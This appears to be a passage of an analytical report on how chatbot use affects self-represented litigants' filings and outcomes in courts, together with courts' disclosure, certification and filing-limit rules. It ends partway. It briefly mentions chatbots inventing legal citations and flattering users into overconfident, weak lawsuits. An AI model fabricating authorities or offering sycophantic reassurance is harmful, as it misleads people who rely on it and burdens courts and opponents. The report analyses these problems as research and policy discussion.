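Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports the dismissals, settlements and wins from these results but omits the fall in losses. A critical reply from Georgetown's law school mentions the fall in losses and the rise in settlements but omits the rise in dismissals. Dismissals and clear losses together fell from 79% to 76%, which is a small improvement if it is real.

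The change in outcomes may reflect a change in who represents themselves. The outcomes seem to cover self-represented defendants as well as plaintiffs, and cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from about 19% of the total to about 9%. Defendants can lose by default, whereas a plaintiff with a weak complaint is more likely to face a dismissal. A smaller share of defendants would therefore mean fewer losses and more dismissals even if nobody's chances had changed. Separate figures for plaintiffs and defendants would show how much this matters.

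Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of self-represented cases has not detectably changed. This is mildly surprising, because easier filing should attract people with weaker claims. But an average over all cases could hide a problem among the minority that used AI, so the complaints themselves are worth examining.

### Finding AI text in complaints

Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

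The last figure is based on 36 of 200 complaints, so the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The figure also includes complaints by lawyers. Most of the documents came from a public archive that depends on uploads by users of a browser extension. These users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers, so complaints by self-represented people are underrepresented. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the share among their complaints is higher than 18%.

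Cohen-Sasson used a larger sample containing only self-represented plaintiffs. He collected 12,842 complaints from 2018–2025 in civil rights cases and in a broad category called "other statutory", where self-representation had grown most. His method scores three features of the writing:

- AI text tends to have sentences of similar length.
- It uses certain words, which earlier research had identified, more often than people do.
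- It repeats itself less, so a passage of a given length contains more different words.

Cohen-Sasson ranks each complaint on each feature and flags those whose ranks average above the 75th percentile. For example, a complaint at the 90th, 80th and 60th percentiles averages about 77 and is flagged. Some people have always written this way, so the method also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson subtracts that earlier rate to estimate the increase. The flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, but by only 4.3 points among those that did, since standard forms leave less room for AI text.

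The quarterly share of flagged complaints closely followed the growth in ChatGPT's users, and the three features began to appear together much more often. Both patterns suggest that the method detects real AI use, though it cannot show whether a particular person used AI. It also misses people who used a chatbot for research or advice but wrote the complaint themselves.

### AI-flagged complaints did worse

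The main comparison covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release that did not use a standard form. The first two rows of the table include only finished cases, 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged.

| Measure | AI-flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
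| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiff had a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |

The differences in dismissals and early endings are too large to be easily explained by chance, but the difference in win rates is not. Only 47 flagged cases and 333 unflagged ones had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won 3 of the flagged cases and 28 of the unflagged ones. One more win among the flagged cases would have raised their rate to 8.5%, slightly above the unflagged rate. The win rates also leave out the many cases that ended in dismissal or settlement, so they don't measure a plaintiff's chance of winning a lawsuit.

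Flagged complaints look more like a lawyer's work because they contain more citations. At the median rates, a 3,000-word complaint would have about 18 citations if flagged and 13 if not. But a federal complaint mainly needs specific facts that make the claim plausible, and Cohen-Sasson suggests that a chatbot may be better at adding citations than at telling the plaintiff's story. He did not measure whether the citations were real or relevant.

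Most flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so habitual litigants alone cannot account for the pattern. The difference in fee waivers, which courts give to people who cannot afford the filing fee, could easily be due to chance.

The higher dismissal rate is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes barely changed. About 17.5% of the finished cases in the comparison had flagged complaints. Adding them to the unflagged cases raises the dismissal rate by only 1.3 points, from 53.6% to 54.9%.

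### What detector errors do to the comparison

People who happen to write like a chatbot must have written some of the flagged complaints themselves. If 17.5% of complaints are flagged and that share has risen 13.9 points since ChatGPT's release, roughly a fifth of the flagged complaints would have been flagged anyway.

Suppose the true figure is 30%, and judges dismissed those human-written complaints at the unflagged rate of 53.6%. If x is the dismissal rate for the complaints that AI really wrote, then:

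0.30 × 53.6% + 0.70 × x = 61.1%

This gives x = 64.3%, so the gap between AI-written and unflagged complaints would be 10.7 points instead of 7.5. Such errors make AI's association with dismissal look weaker than it is. AI-written complaints that the flag misses would usually have the same effect, because they make the two groups more alike.

However, the result depends on who is wrongly flagged. Someone who copies a website template might file a complaint with uniform sentences and varied vocabulary, and also have a poor case. If judges dismissed 80% of the wrongly flagged complaints, x would be only 53.0%, slightly below the unflagged rate. AI use would then not explain the higher dismissal rate among flagged complaints.

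### Did AI make the cases worse?

Even a perfect detector could not show that AI caused the dismissals. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use a chatbot because lawyers have already turned them down. First-time filers probably make more mistakes whatever tool they use, and more of the flagged complaints came from them. Courts in different regions may also dismiss cases at different rates, and the flagged share ranged from about 15% in the federal appeals region that includes California to 33% in the one that includes Colorado.

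Timing can also distort the comparison, though Shah and Levy's correction would help with this. Suppose AI has no effect, and judges dismiss half of all cases after six months while the other half end otherwise after 18 months. By autumn 2025, every case from early 2023 has finished, and half were dismissed. Of the cases from early 2025, only the dismissals have finished. Because AI use grew quickly, flagged complaints are more likely to be recent, so the finished ones will have a higher dismissal rate and will have ended sooner, even though AI changed nothing.

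Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still open. He compares flagged and unflagged complaints from the same overall period, but this does not solve the problem if most of the flagged ones were filed near the end of that period. A better comparison would match complaints filed in the same quarter and follow each for the same number of days.

He proposes two ways that AI could still be responsible, apart from the overconfidence that sycophancy may encourage. A chatbot may improve a complaint's legal style but not its substance, and easier drafting may lead people to file weak cases that the work of writing a complaint used to discourage. His data cannot separate these explanations, and nobody has traced dismissed complaints to a chatbot's flattery in a large sample.

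The dismissal gap is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence that a given person would do better without a chatbot, because that person might otherwise file a handwritten complaint or none at all.

### What else could be driving the filings

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that Shah and Levy overstated AI's role in the rise in filings. Its main alternative explanation is economic distress. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more lower-income borrowers fell behind on their payments. Creditors sue such borrowers, who cannot afford lawyers. The paper also notes that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the Great Recession, when AI could not have played a part.

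Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes a similar argument in Law360 Pulse. He says people obviously use AI to write filings, because they use it to write everything, but nobody has shown that it leads to lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached court.

Shah and Levy acknowledge that they do not identify a causal effect. Everyone with an internet connection got access to chatbots at about the same time, so the study has no group without access to compare with, only the years before. Their argument depends on how stable those years were and how sharp the change was.

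However, economic distress does not explain the details well. If the main cause were creditors suing people over debts, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but it fell. Distress could still lead people to sue, for example over a foreclosure or an error on a credit report. But the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after, according to Cohen-Sasson. Applying those rates to his average filing counts, which rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, suggests that cases with a waiver grew by about 550 a quarter and cases without one by about 1,720. Roughly three-quarters of the growth therefore came from people who did not get a waiver, although many of them may have been unable to afford a lawyer.

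Georgetown Law also argues that the upward trend began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy's figures from the database that Cohen-Sasson used give this some support, with the self-represented share rising from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022. But the share had also been 14.1% in 2019, so this rise looks like a recovery from a pandemic dip. The share then rose well above that level, to 19.9% in 2025.

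A more promising alternative explanation is the decline in federal enforcement. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits and lost most of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on these agencies may now be suing for themselves, especially over civil rights and consumer credit. This would explain why the growth is among plaintiffs and in those kinds of cases. It cannot explain the whole rise, because filings in the 2024 fiscal year were already about 8,300 above the old average, before the administration responsible took office in January 2025. Cuts to enforcement could account for part of the further increase of 10,000 in 2025.

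The criticisms of AI detectors are also only partly convincing. Georgetown Law points out that the study supporting Pangram's accuracy did not test it on legal documents, and that detectors can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. But a detector that often made this mistake should have flagged more than 1 of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. The reply wrongly describes every filing in the sample as self-represented. The sample actually contains too few self-represented people to show how the detector performs on their writing. The reply also cites evidence that paraphrasing hides AI text from detectors, which would make the 18% figure too low.

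AI has probably contributed substantially to the rise in filings, since the growth is widespread and began soon after capable chatbots appeared. All but six states had more self-represented filings in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. That pattern rules out local causes, but not national ones such as the economy and federal policy. Neither study estimates AI's share of the rise after accounting for these.

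Georgetown Law's remaining objection is to the word "burden". It says Shah and Levy blame poor people for using the only help they can afford, and give too little attention to companies that may use AI to file debt cases in bulk. The criticism of their tone is fair, and the workload also rose in represented cases. But courts still have to handle the extra filings, however sympathetic the people who file them.

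### The same win rate on more cases

More filings can produce more wins even if the success rate is low. If 1% of self-represented plaintiffs win, an increase from 4,152 to 6,423 filings a quarter raises the number of wins from about 42 to about 64. Cohen-Sasson makes the same point without the numbers. The increase in filings also adds about 2,250 plaintiffs who do not win a judgment, although some of them settle.

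The 1% rate is a round number for illustration, and the real rate is lower. The calculation also assumes that the new cases are as good as the old ones. Settlements probably matter more. Shah and Levy found that settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Some of the people who settled would otherwise have received nothing. The records do not show the amounts, so a $200 settlement counts the same as a $200,000 one.

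Some plaintiffs who lose may still value having a judge consider their complaint. Others will have paid a $405 filing fee and spent months on a case that ended before the defendant answered. Court records lack the information needed to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, such as how much the winners gained and the losers gave up.

### Lynn White, Staci Dennett and other successes

Some people have done well with AI. Lynn White of Long Beach, California, had fallen behind on payments for her mobile home. Marcus reports in *The new public defender* that she lost her eviction case with a court-appointed lawyer and then handled the appeal herself. She used ChatGPT and Perplexity to examine the judge's decisions, research the law and draft her responses. She got the eviction notice overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent.

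White says she could never have won without AI. Her claim is credible because she had no money for a lawyer and the appeal required a lot of legal writing. Appeals also suit chatbots in one respect, because the main task is to find legal mistakes in the written trial record, which leaves fewer missing facts for the chatbot to overlook. Her success is therefore weaker evidence of how well a chatbot would handle a first complaint, where the plaintiff has to decide which facts matter.

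Staci Dennett had ChatGPT criticize her arguments in a debt dispute, telling it to act as a Harvard law professor and continue until they earned an A-plus. Futurism reports that the opposing lawyers later wrote that she could do legal work professionally. Their compliment is good evidence that her writing was convincing, but it does not show whether she got better terms than she would have without AI.

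Another litigant had a narrower success. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes Amr Abouelmagd, a father in an international custody dispute who used ChatGPT to help write his motions. In December 2025, Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor issued an order in his favor. His ex-wife had no lawyer either, so the case doesn't show that someone using a chatbot can beat a lawyer.

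Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations without finding one to take the cases. He told Law360 Pulse that AI had helped him find errors in his opponents' filings and resist threats to make him pay their legal fees. In August 2026 he partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. That got him past the stage where many flagged complaints fail, but he had not yet won a case.

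James Tyminski, an Ohio defense lawyer quoted in the same article, describes the opposite result. A plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints that he believes she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and then threw out the case. Tyminski thinks she would have recovered something if she had hired a lawyer.

These stories show that a self-represented person can win with a chatbot's help. However many there are, they can't show how often that happens, because nobody counts the people who tried the same thing and failed. We also can't know whether White's appeal would have ended differently without ChatGPT.

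### What is missing from state courts

Federal courts are a poor guide to the typical self-represented litigant, who is often a defendant in state court, because the federal growth is among plaintiffs. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts, where fees are lower and rules are simpler, but they have not yet published state-court results.

Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. The rate may be lower elsewhere because those counties are at the center of the AI industry. Signs of AI in a complaint also do not show that AI led to the lawsuit. The full title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* calls proving the connection "another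 matter".

For people sued by creditors or landlords, the most useful measure would be how many respond in time and avoid a default judgment. The federal studies would not show an improvement in that number.

A randomized trial would give the clearest answer, because it would assign people to use AI or not at random. There are trials of related tools. Stanford University (2026) is testing a new eviction-notice system that combines paper notices, text-message reminders and free remote access to court documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for people who review requests for default judgments in debt cases, and found that it made them faster and more accurate. This could protect defendants who never respond, since a reviewer might catch a defective claim. The paper also describes earlier trials of AI on legal tasks, including one in which GPT-4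 helped 59 law students work much faster with little change in quality.

None of these trials, and apparently no other published trial, gave a chatbot to self-represented litigants and followed their cases to the end. A court's self-help center could run such a trial by offering its usual help to all visitors and a chatbot to a random half of them. Researchers could compare how many people in each half met their deadlines, how their cases ended and how much money they paid or received.

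## What courts require of litigants who use AI

Courts are already making rules for AI-assisted filings, before experiments have shown whether chatbots help the people who use them. Some courts issue disclosure orders, which require a party to say whether they used AI to prepare a document. Some require a certification, a signed statement that the party has checked the citations. Courts also enforce a verification duty, which requires a party to make sure that the law and facts in a filing are real and accurate, regardless of how it was drafted. Judges can also cap the length of a person's filings or refuse to accept more of them.

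### What each tool can catch

| Tool | What the litigant must do | What the court learns | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say whether, and sometimes how, they used AI | That a document may need closer checking | Nothing by itself, but it can prompt someone to look for false law or unreliable evidence |
| Certification | Sign a statement that they checked the citations | That the litigant knew about the duty to check | Fabricated authority, if the litigant looks up each case; misused authority, if they also read and understand it |
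| Verification duty with sanctions | Check everything, without having to say so | Nothing until someone finds an error | Both kinds of false law, but often only after the opponent or judge has spent time on them |
| Limits on filing | Write less, or stop filing | Nothing about AI | Repetition and sheer volume, but not a false citation in a short document |

Courts often combine disclosure and certification requirements. The order against Jack Owoc, the Florida defendant who cited invented cases, imposes both. With the disclosure, the judge knows when to be careful, and the certification makes it hard for Owoc to claim later that he did not know he had to check. Neither would stop him from citing a real case for a point it does not support, if he checked only that the case exists.

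A litigant might also sign a false certification in good faith, after asking the chatbot whether its cases are real and getting a reassuring answer. Precise wording can help. The Fair Work Commission's *Exposure draft* (2026), a sample form published in March by Australia's national workplace tribunal, told applicants to make sure that the cases and legislation they cited existed and "stand for the legal positions attributed to them", and that every quotation was correct and came from the right source. Someone who reads that at least knows that finding a case's name in a database is not enough.

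### Rules in seven courts and tribunals

| Court and date | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. District Court, Southern District of Florida: order in the Owoc case (2025) | Disclose any AI use in every filing and certify that he checked every citation | Only Owoc, who had no lawyer |
| U.S. District Court, Middle District of Florida: standing order | Avoid filing false law; sanctions may exceed what proper research would have cost | Everyone, with or without a lawyer |
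| Florida state courts: amended rules (May 2026) | Verify that authorities exist and are "accurately cited" | Everyone who files |
| Employment tribunals, England and Wales: presidential guidance (June 22, 2026) | Avoid fabricated authorities; a party who behaves unreasonably may have to pay the other side's costs | Lawyers and self-represented people |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia: rules (February 1, 2026) | Submit no fabricated evidence, including evidence that AI created or altered | All participants |
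| Federal Court of Australia: practice note (April 16, 2026) | Disclose whether and how they used generative AI | Parties |
| Fair Work Commission, Australia: guidance note (October 20, 2026) | Disclose AI use, verify the content and make specific declarations; the March sample form warned of dismissal or costs | All parties and their representatives |

The rules can differ greatly even within one state, as they do between the two federal courts in Florida. The judge in Owoc's case issued an order that applies only to him, after catching him, while the standing order applies to everyone in advance. The state rule is the most demanding for a layperson because it also covers misused legal authority.

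British Columbia's rule covers evidence, such as a doctored photograph or message, but not false legal citations. Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, calls it half of an answer. Australia's Federal Court has a broader rule. Its practice note requires parties to use generative AI "appropriately, responsibly and with due care" and to disclose that use, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*.

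In England, employers' lawyers are already preparing to use the penalties. In *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know*, Emma McIlveen advises them to treat a claimant who used an AI claim generator as a litigant in person but hold them to the same procedural duties. She also recommends checking every authority and warning the claimant that unreasonable conduct could lead to a costs order. In an October 2025 case against Ryanair, Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission called the use of fabricated authorities an "abuse of process". A costs warning may deter hopeless claims, but it could also frighten someone with a good claim and one bad citation into giving up.

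### The Fair Work Commission puts the question on the form

The Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal claims, has the most detailed of these rules. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) explains that a party who uses generative AI to prepare a document must say so in the document and describe how they used it. Legal research counts as a use, so someone who wrote every word themselves may still need to disclose that they used AI. HCAMag's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* adds that the rules cover applications, submissions and witness statements in all cases about individual rights.

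The Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, says the rules respond to "unprecedented growth" in its workload, which he attributes mainly to applicants' use of AI rather than to changes in the labor market. The workload has risen more than 70% in three years, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*. A research report for the Commission found that about 40% of surveyed applicants had used generative AI.

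These numbers make it unlikely that AI explains all of the growth. If the Commission used to receive 100 cases and now receives 170, the extra 70 are 41% of the new total, about the share of applicants who used AI. AI could explain the whole increase only if almost none of those applicants would have filed without it. It could more easily explain half. However, this calculation measures workload by the number of cases, and AI may also add work by making each case longer.

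A disclosure rule has little value if the people it binds have never heard of it. Unlike lawyers, most self-represented litigants probably don't read practice notes. The Fair Work Commission's *President's statement* (2026) proposed a good solution in March, which was to add a section on AI use to every form and to the templates for submissions and witness statements. An applicant cannot easily miss a question on a form they have to fill in. By contrast, the Commission's draft *Guidance Note* (2026) said that the Commission would amend the rules as AI developed. It made parties responsible for keeping up to date, which is a lot to expect of someone with a single case.

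McNamara (2026) reports in *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* that the final rules have been generally praised, but that experts wonder how they will work in practice. The Commission published the rules shortly after a self-represented litigant won a case there with AI's help, so some applicants evidently use AI well.

### Where disclosure helps

Disclosure is most useful for witness statements, because a witness is supposed to give their own account. didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement invalidate* describes an English employment case in which the claimant had used ChatGPT to draft one, which the other side argued was impermissible. The tribunal considered the use of AI when it weighed the evidence. It was satisfied that the evidence had been adequately tested, because the claimant, whose first language was Greek, testified again in Greek through a translator,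 and the other side had plenty of opportunity to ask questions. If nobody had known about ChatGPT, the tribunal might have mistaken the chatbot's wording for the claimant's.

This example also shows why banning AI-drafted statements would be a mistake. A witness who speaks limited English may describe events more accurately with a chatbot's help. The danger is that the chatbot adds a detail the witness does not remember, and questioning the witness is a good way to detect this.

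For other documents, disclosure can help a judge decide what to check first, and being asked about AI use may remind a litigant to check the document. English judges can get some of these benefits without a disclosure order. UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) summarizes official advice that judges may ask unrepresented parties whether they used AI and checked the results. The advice also lists signs of AI use, such as American spelling and unfamiliar citations to American cases. A judge who asks at a hearing can follow up on a vague answer, but by then the opponent may have spent hours checking a false citation. A disclosure in the document would have alerted them at the start.

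### Why disclosure does little about false citations

When a litigant truthfully discloses using AI, the judge still has the same citations to check. Suppose a tribunal receives 400 applications prepared with AI, and 20 of them cite an invented case. If 300 of the applicants disclose their AI use, and they are as careful as the other 100, staff who check only the disclosed applications will find about 15 of the 20 and miss about five. They will also have treated about 285 applications with no invented cases as suspect. If careless people are less likely to disclose, the staff will miss more than five.

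Staff could instead look up the citations in all 1,000 applications. This would find nearly all 20 without asking anyone whether they used AI. Software can do much of the work, although a person has to follow up when a database lacks a genuine case. Looking up every citation would also find invented cases that a litigant copied from someone else's AI-written template without knowing where they came from.

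Dishonest litigants are a harder problem. Slaw proposes that AI-generated evidence should carry no weight until the party offering it shows where it came from and why a court should trust it. It concedes that this would work only when the litigant discloses the AI use or an opponent objects. The rule would therefore burden honest litigants more than those who hide their use of AI.

Even honest people may not know what to disclose. The Australian sample form listed ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini as examples of generative AI. But people may not think they are using Gemini when they read the AI summary above ordinary search results, or using AI at all when their word processor rewrites a sentence. Courts get more useful answers by asking how a person used AI, as they do under both Australian rules, than by asking a yes-or-no question, because using AI to correct grammar is much less risky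 than using it to find cases.

Some lawyers consider AI-specific rules unnecessary. *Deploying artificial intelligence responsibly* argues that existing procedure already makes both lawyers and litigants in person responsible for what they submit, and that it does not matter "what generated the words". This rule is sound for assigning blame but does less to prevent mistakes, because many litigants do not know that chatbots invent cases. A form could warn them of this, list the checks they need to make and ask for a link to each case, without having to ask whether they used AI.

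### When a filing looks AI-written

A disclosure could also prejudice a judge against a sound argument. Judges sometimes react to suspected AI use even when nobody has disclosed it. 2 Hare Court (2026), a London barristers' chambers, describes a self-represented claimant who was challenging a council's decision in the High Court. The council said the dispute was now academic, meaning that a ruling would make no practical difference. The claimant's written response discussed "academicity". The judge had first read that word the same week, in an identically formatted document from another self-represented claimant. The judge was concerned that the material was AI-generated, expressed uncertainty about its origin and declined to decide the claim.

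The matching word and layout were reasonable grounds for suspecting chatbot use, but not evidence that the claimant was wrong about whether the dispute still mattered. The judge may have had good separate reasons for not deciding the claim, so the case does not prove that suspicion changed the result. But a litigant who reads about it might well decide not to mention using AI.

New Law Journal's *AI in the dock* reports that Alan Ma of Birmingham City University examined seven recent cases and warns that judges are starting to discount submissions merely because they look like ChatGPT's work. He thinks this is unfair to the many litigants who use it honestly, and recommends verification protocols and better training in AI. Orders to disclose AI use might make the problem worse by labeling every such document. They might also help, since a frank statement of how the litigant used AI and what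 they checked could reassure a judge who already suspects it. An experiment that gave judges the same filing with and without a disclosure could show which effect is larger. Disclosure may also hurt the litigant by prompting the other side to ask for the chats themselves.

Some judges accept AI as a normal part of preparing a case. In November 2026, a High Court judge let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had paid for a subscription to an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). This makes careful research more affordable for people who win, but doesn't help those who lose or who, like Owoc, cannot pay for a research tool.

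### How to measure whether people comply

The Fair Work Commission can check whether disclosure works by comparing disclosure rates with its survey, which found that about 40% of applicants had used AI before the new rules took effect on October 20. If only 10% now disclose it, many users are probably staying silent or misunderstanding the question, unless the rules have persuaded them to stop using AI. The comparison would be rough, because people may answer an anonymous survey more freely than a form that could make them lose their case.

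To measure whether filings had improved, the Commission could sample documents from before and after October 20, look up every citation, and compare the shares that were fabricated or misused. A high disclosure rate would not show improvement. The Commission could also count how many claims it dismissed only for breaking the AI rules, since losing a valid claim over an unanswered question would seriously harm a worker.

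### A 300-page skeleton argument

A chatbot can make a case much more expensive by writing too much, even if every citation is genuine. Employment Cases Update's *Practice and procedure* describes an extreme example, *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, in which the claimant used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals in Great Britain, ruled on the case in September 2026.

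A skeleton argument should be a short outline of the points a party will make at a hearing. This one was about 132,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a judge would need almost nine hours to read it once. If the opponent's lawyer charged £250 an hour, reading it once would cost £2,200, before any work on a reply.

An employment tribunal struck out Hancox's claims (ended them without a full hearing) in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr T Hancox v NFU others* records that the other side had applied for this in March of that year. They relied on a rule that allows a tribunal to strike out a claim if a party has conducted the case in a scandalous, unreasonable or vexatious way. The appeal was about that one ruling, so a useful skeleton argument would have concentrated on what the tribunal got wrong in it.

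In *Ayinde*, a 2025 case, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against reliable sources. The Employment Appeal Tribunal later extended the principles from that case to everyone. Legal Futures' *Court issues stark warning to lawyers over AI-generated fake cases* quotes Victoria Sharp, a senior judge, on the "serious implications for the administration of justice" if people misuse AI. She addressed much of her warning to the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers, who can train and supervise their staff. Self-represented litigants have nobody to train or supervise them, so clear instructions matter more when the same principles apply to them.

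A page limit solves the problem of overlong filings, which the duty to check sources does not. It applies to everyone, so the judge does not need to guess who used AI. The main disadvantage is that a layperson may not know which points to cut. A chatbot can shorten the document, but it may cut a winning argument to keep the litigant's favorite.

In another employment case, the Law Gazette reports, a claimant asked the tribunal to reconsider its award and sent it four documents totaling 47 pages. The judge said they appeared to be AI-written and were long, repetitive and hard to understand in places. She explained that a tribunal finds it easier to follow points that people write out themselves, "in a single document, using their own words", but she did not demand a certification. Her advice is good for someone explaining what happened at work, but less helpful to a person who writes poorly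 or has to answer a legal argument.

### Donald Sauve and the order to shred

Judges can go further and stop a person from filing at all. After his divorce, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man, sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge in federal court. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes the case, drawing on a New York Times report. Sauve wrote his first complaint by hand and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction, the legal power to hear the case.

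Three months later, Sauve used ChatGPT and Claude to prepare a new complaint. This one was neatly typed and came with 50 more filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of decisions that supposedly supported him. The court had to read each filing, catalog it and enter it in the public docket. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. He wrote that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to search them for facts or arguments. He ordered that any future filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice".

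A disclosure order would have made little difference here, because the main burden was the number of filings, and knowing that a chatbot had written them would not have reduced that burden. A certification might have led Sauve to check the decisions in his synthesis, but citing real cases would not have given the court jurisdiction. Sauve's chatbots could have helped him most by explaining why the court had dismissed the first complaint and whether any court could hear his grievance. He told the Times that he plans to use AI to produce "SCOTUS-grade" filings, meaning good enough for the Supreme Court, so he apparently still thinks that better writing is what he needs.

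The shredding order protects the court's time, but if Sauve someday sends a sound argument, nobody may read it. A less drastic restriction requires a person to get permission before filing, so a judge looks briefly at each new document and rejects those with no merit. Owoc's judge rejected such a restriction as too severe, but Sauve had filed far more. Even so, reviewing a short request takes a judge little time, and Sauve could file again with permission if his circumstances changed.

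Schiltz calls the growth in such filings "an existential threat to the federal courts". Other judges are more hopeful. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, wrote in a recent decision that AI has "great promise for enhancing access to justice" for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Both could be right, since people can use the same drafting tools for good claims and hopeless ones.

Courts could also respond by handling cases faster. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or to special procedures that sort them early. They also propose letting judges use AI more. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy says AI could do some of the courts' routine work while people still do the judging. These changes would take money and time, but unlike a filing restriction, they would not keep anyone out of court.

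### Guidance without endorsing a product

Litigants mostly receive warnings and sanctions after they have chosen an AI tool. Courts could advise them earlier, but are reluctant to recommend a product whose answers they cannot guarantee. Alaska's court system tried to solve this problem, as its administrative director, Stacey Marz, explained in a webinar that Butler describes.

Marz's team first tried to sort uses of AI into traffic-light categories, with examples of good prompts. They gave up after several drafts because the examples tended to sound like endorsements and the same use could be safe in one situation and risky in another. For instance, asking a chatbot to explain what a deadline is carries little risk, but a litigant who asks it for the deadline in a particular case could lose that case if the answer is wrong.

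The team decided to train the clerks, librarians and self-help staff who already talk to litigants. When someone brings an AI-written draft to the counter, staff might say, "Many people are exploring AI tools right now", and offer to discuss how the tools fit with the court's requirements. They can then explain why filings need extra care and point the person to the court's forms and instructions. Under the guidance, staff should assume that a flawed filing is a sincere attempt to comply, which makes it easier for a litigant to admit where a draft came from.

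This approach lets staff respond to a litigant's specific document, which a general notice cannot do. Its main weakness is that it helps only people who contact the court before they file, and Butler notes that many courts have no dealings with litigants until then. Someone who files online may never meet a clerk. Staff must also avoid giving legal advice when they provide legal information, so they can explain that a citation needs checking but may not be able to say whether the case helps the litigant.

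Two of England's most senior judges, the lady chief justice and the head of civil justice, Geoffrey Vos, have spoken well of AI as a way for people without lawyers to put a claim together, the Law Gazette reports. Their support may make people less afraid to admit using AI, but it is not guidance on how to use it safely.

A court can also build its own chatbot from its own procedures and verified information. This should reduce the risk of invented cases, outdated requirements and rules from the wrong jurisdiction. Alaska's court system expected its version to take three months, but it took more than a year because of the testing and correction. The court still added a warning that the answers might not be right in every situation.

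## Whether the other side can obtain the chats

If a litigant tells the court about using AI, the opponent may want the conversations as well, and these can be damaging. People may admit to a chatbot that they misread a lease, or mention the lowest offer they would accept. Some paste in letters from their own lawyer, as Dela Torre did in the dispute behind Nippon Life v. OpenAI. Even a good habit, such as asking for criticism, can create a record that helps the opponent. Staci Dennett, who told ChatGPT to tear her arguments apart, would have ended up with a written list of the weaknesses in her case.

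In a civil case, the opponent can demand the chats in discovery, ask about them at a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) or send the chatbot's provider a subpoena, a formal demand for records. Prosecutors can also use a search warrant. Whether these methods work depends mainly on two legal protections.

### Privilege and work product

| | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
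|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, made to get or give legal advice | Material prepared for a lawsuit, or because someone expects one |
| Who has to be involved | A lawyer | In federal civil cases, the party or the party's representative |
| What usually ends it | Voluntarily sharing the communication with an outsider | Sharing the material with the opponent, or in a way likely to reach the opponent |

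An opponent can sometimes overcome work-product protection by showing a substantial need for the material, but a lawyer's opinions and legal theories are much harder to obtain.

Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If a tenant tells ChatGPT that she paid her rent late, the landlord may be unable to get the chat, but his lawyer can still ask her under oath when she paid.

Someone without a lawyer can seldom claim attorney-client privilege. *AI Discovery*, a second database by Charlotin, lists the case of Littiece Jones, who was suing Delta Air Lines on her own. She had ChatGPT open during her deposition and refused to say whether she was typing information into it, citing attorney-client privilege. The court rejected the claim and told her to answer questions without AI. Self-represented litigants therefore have to rely mostly on work-product protection.

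### Sohyon Warner's ChatGPT preparation

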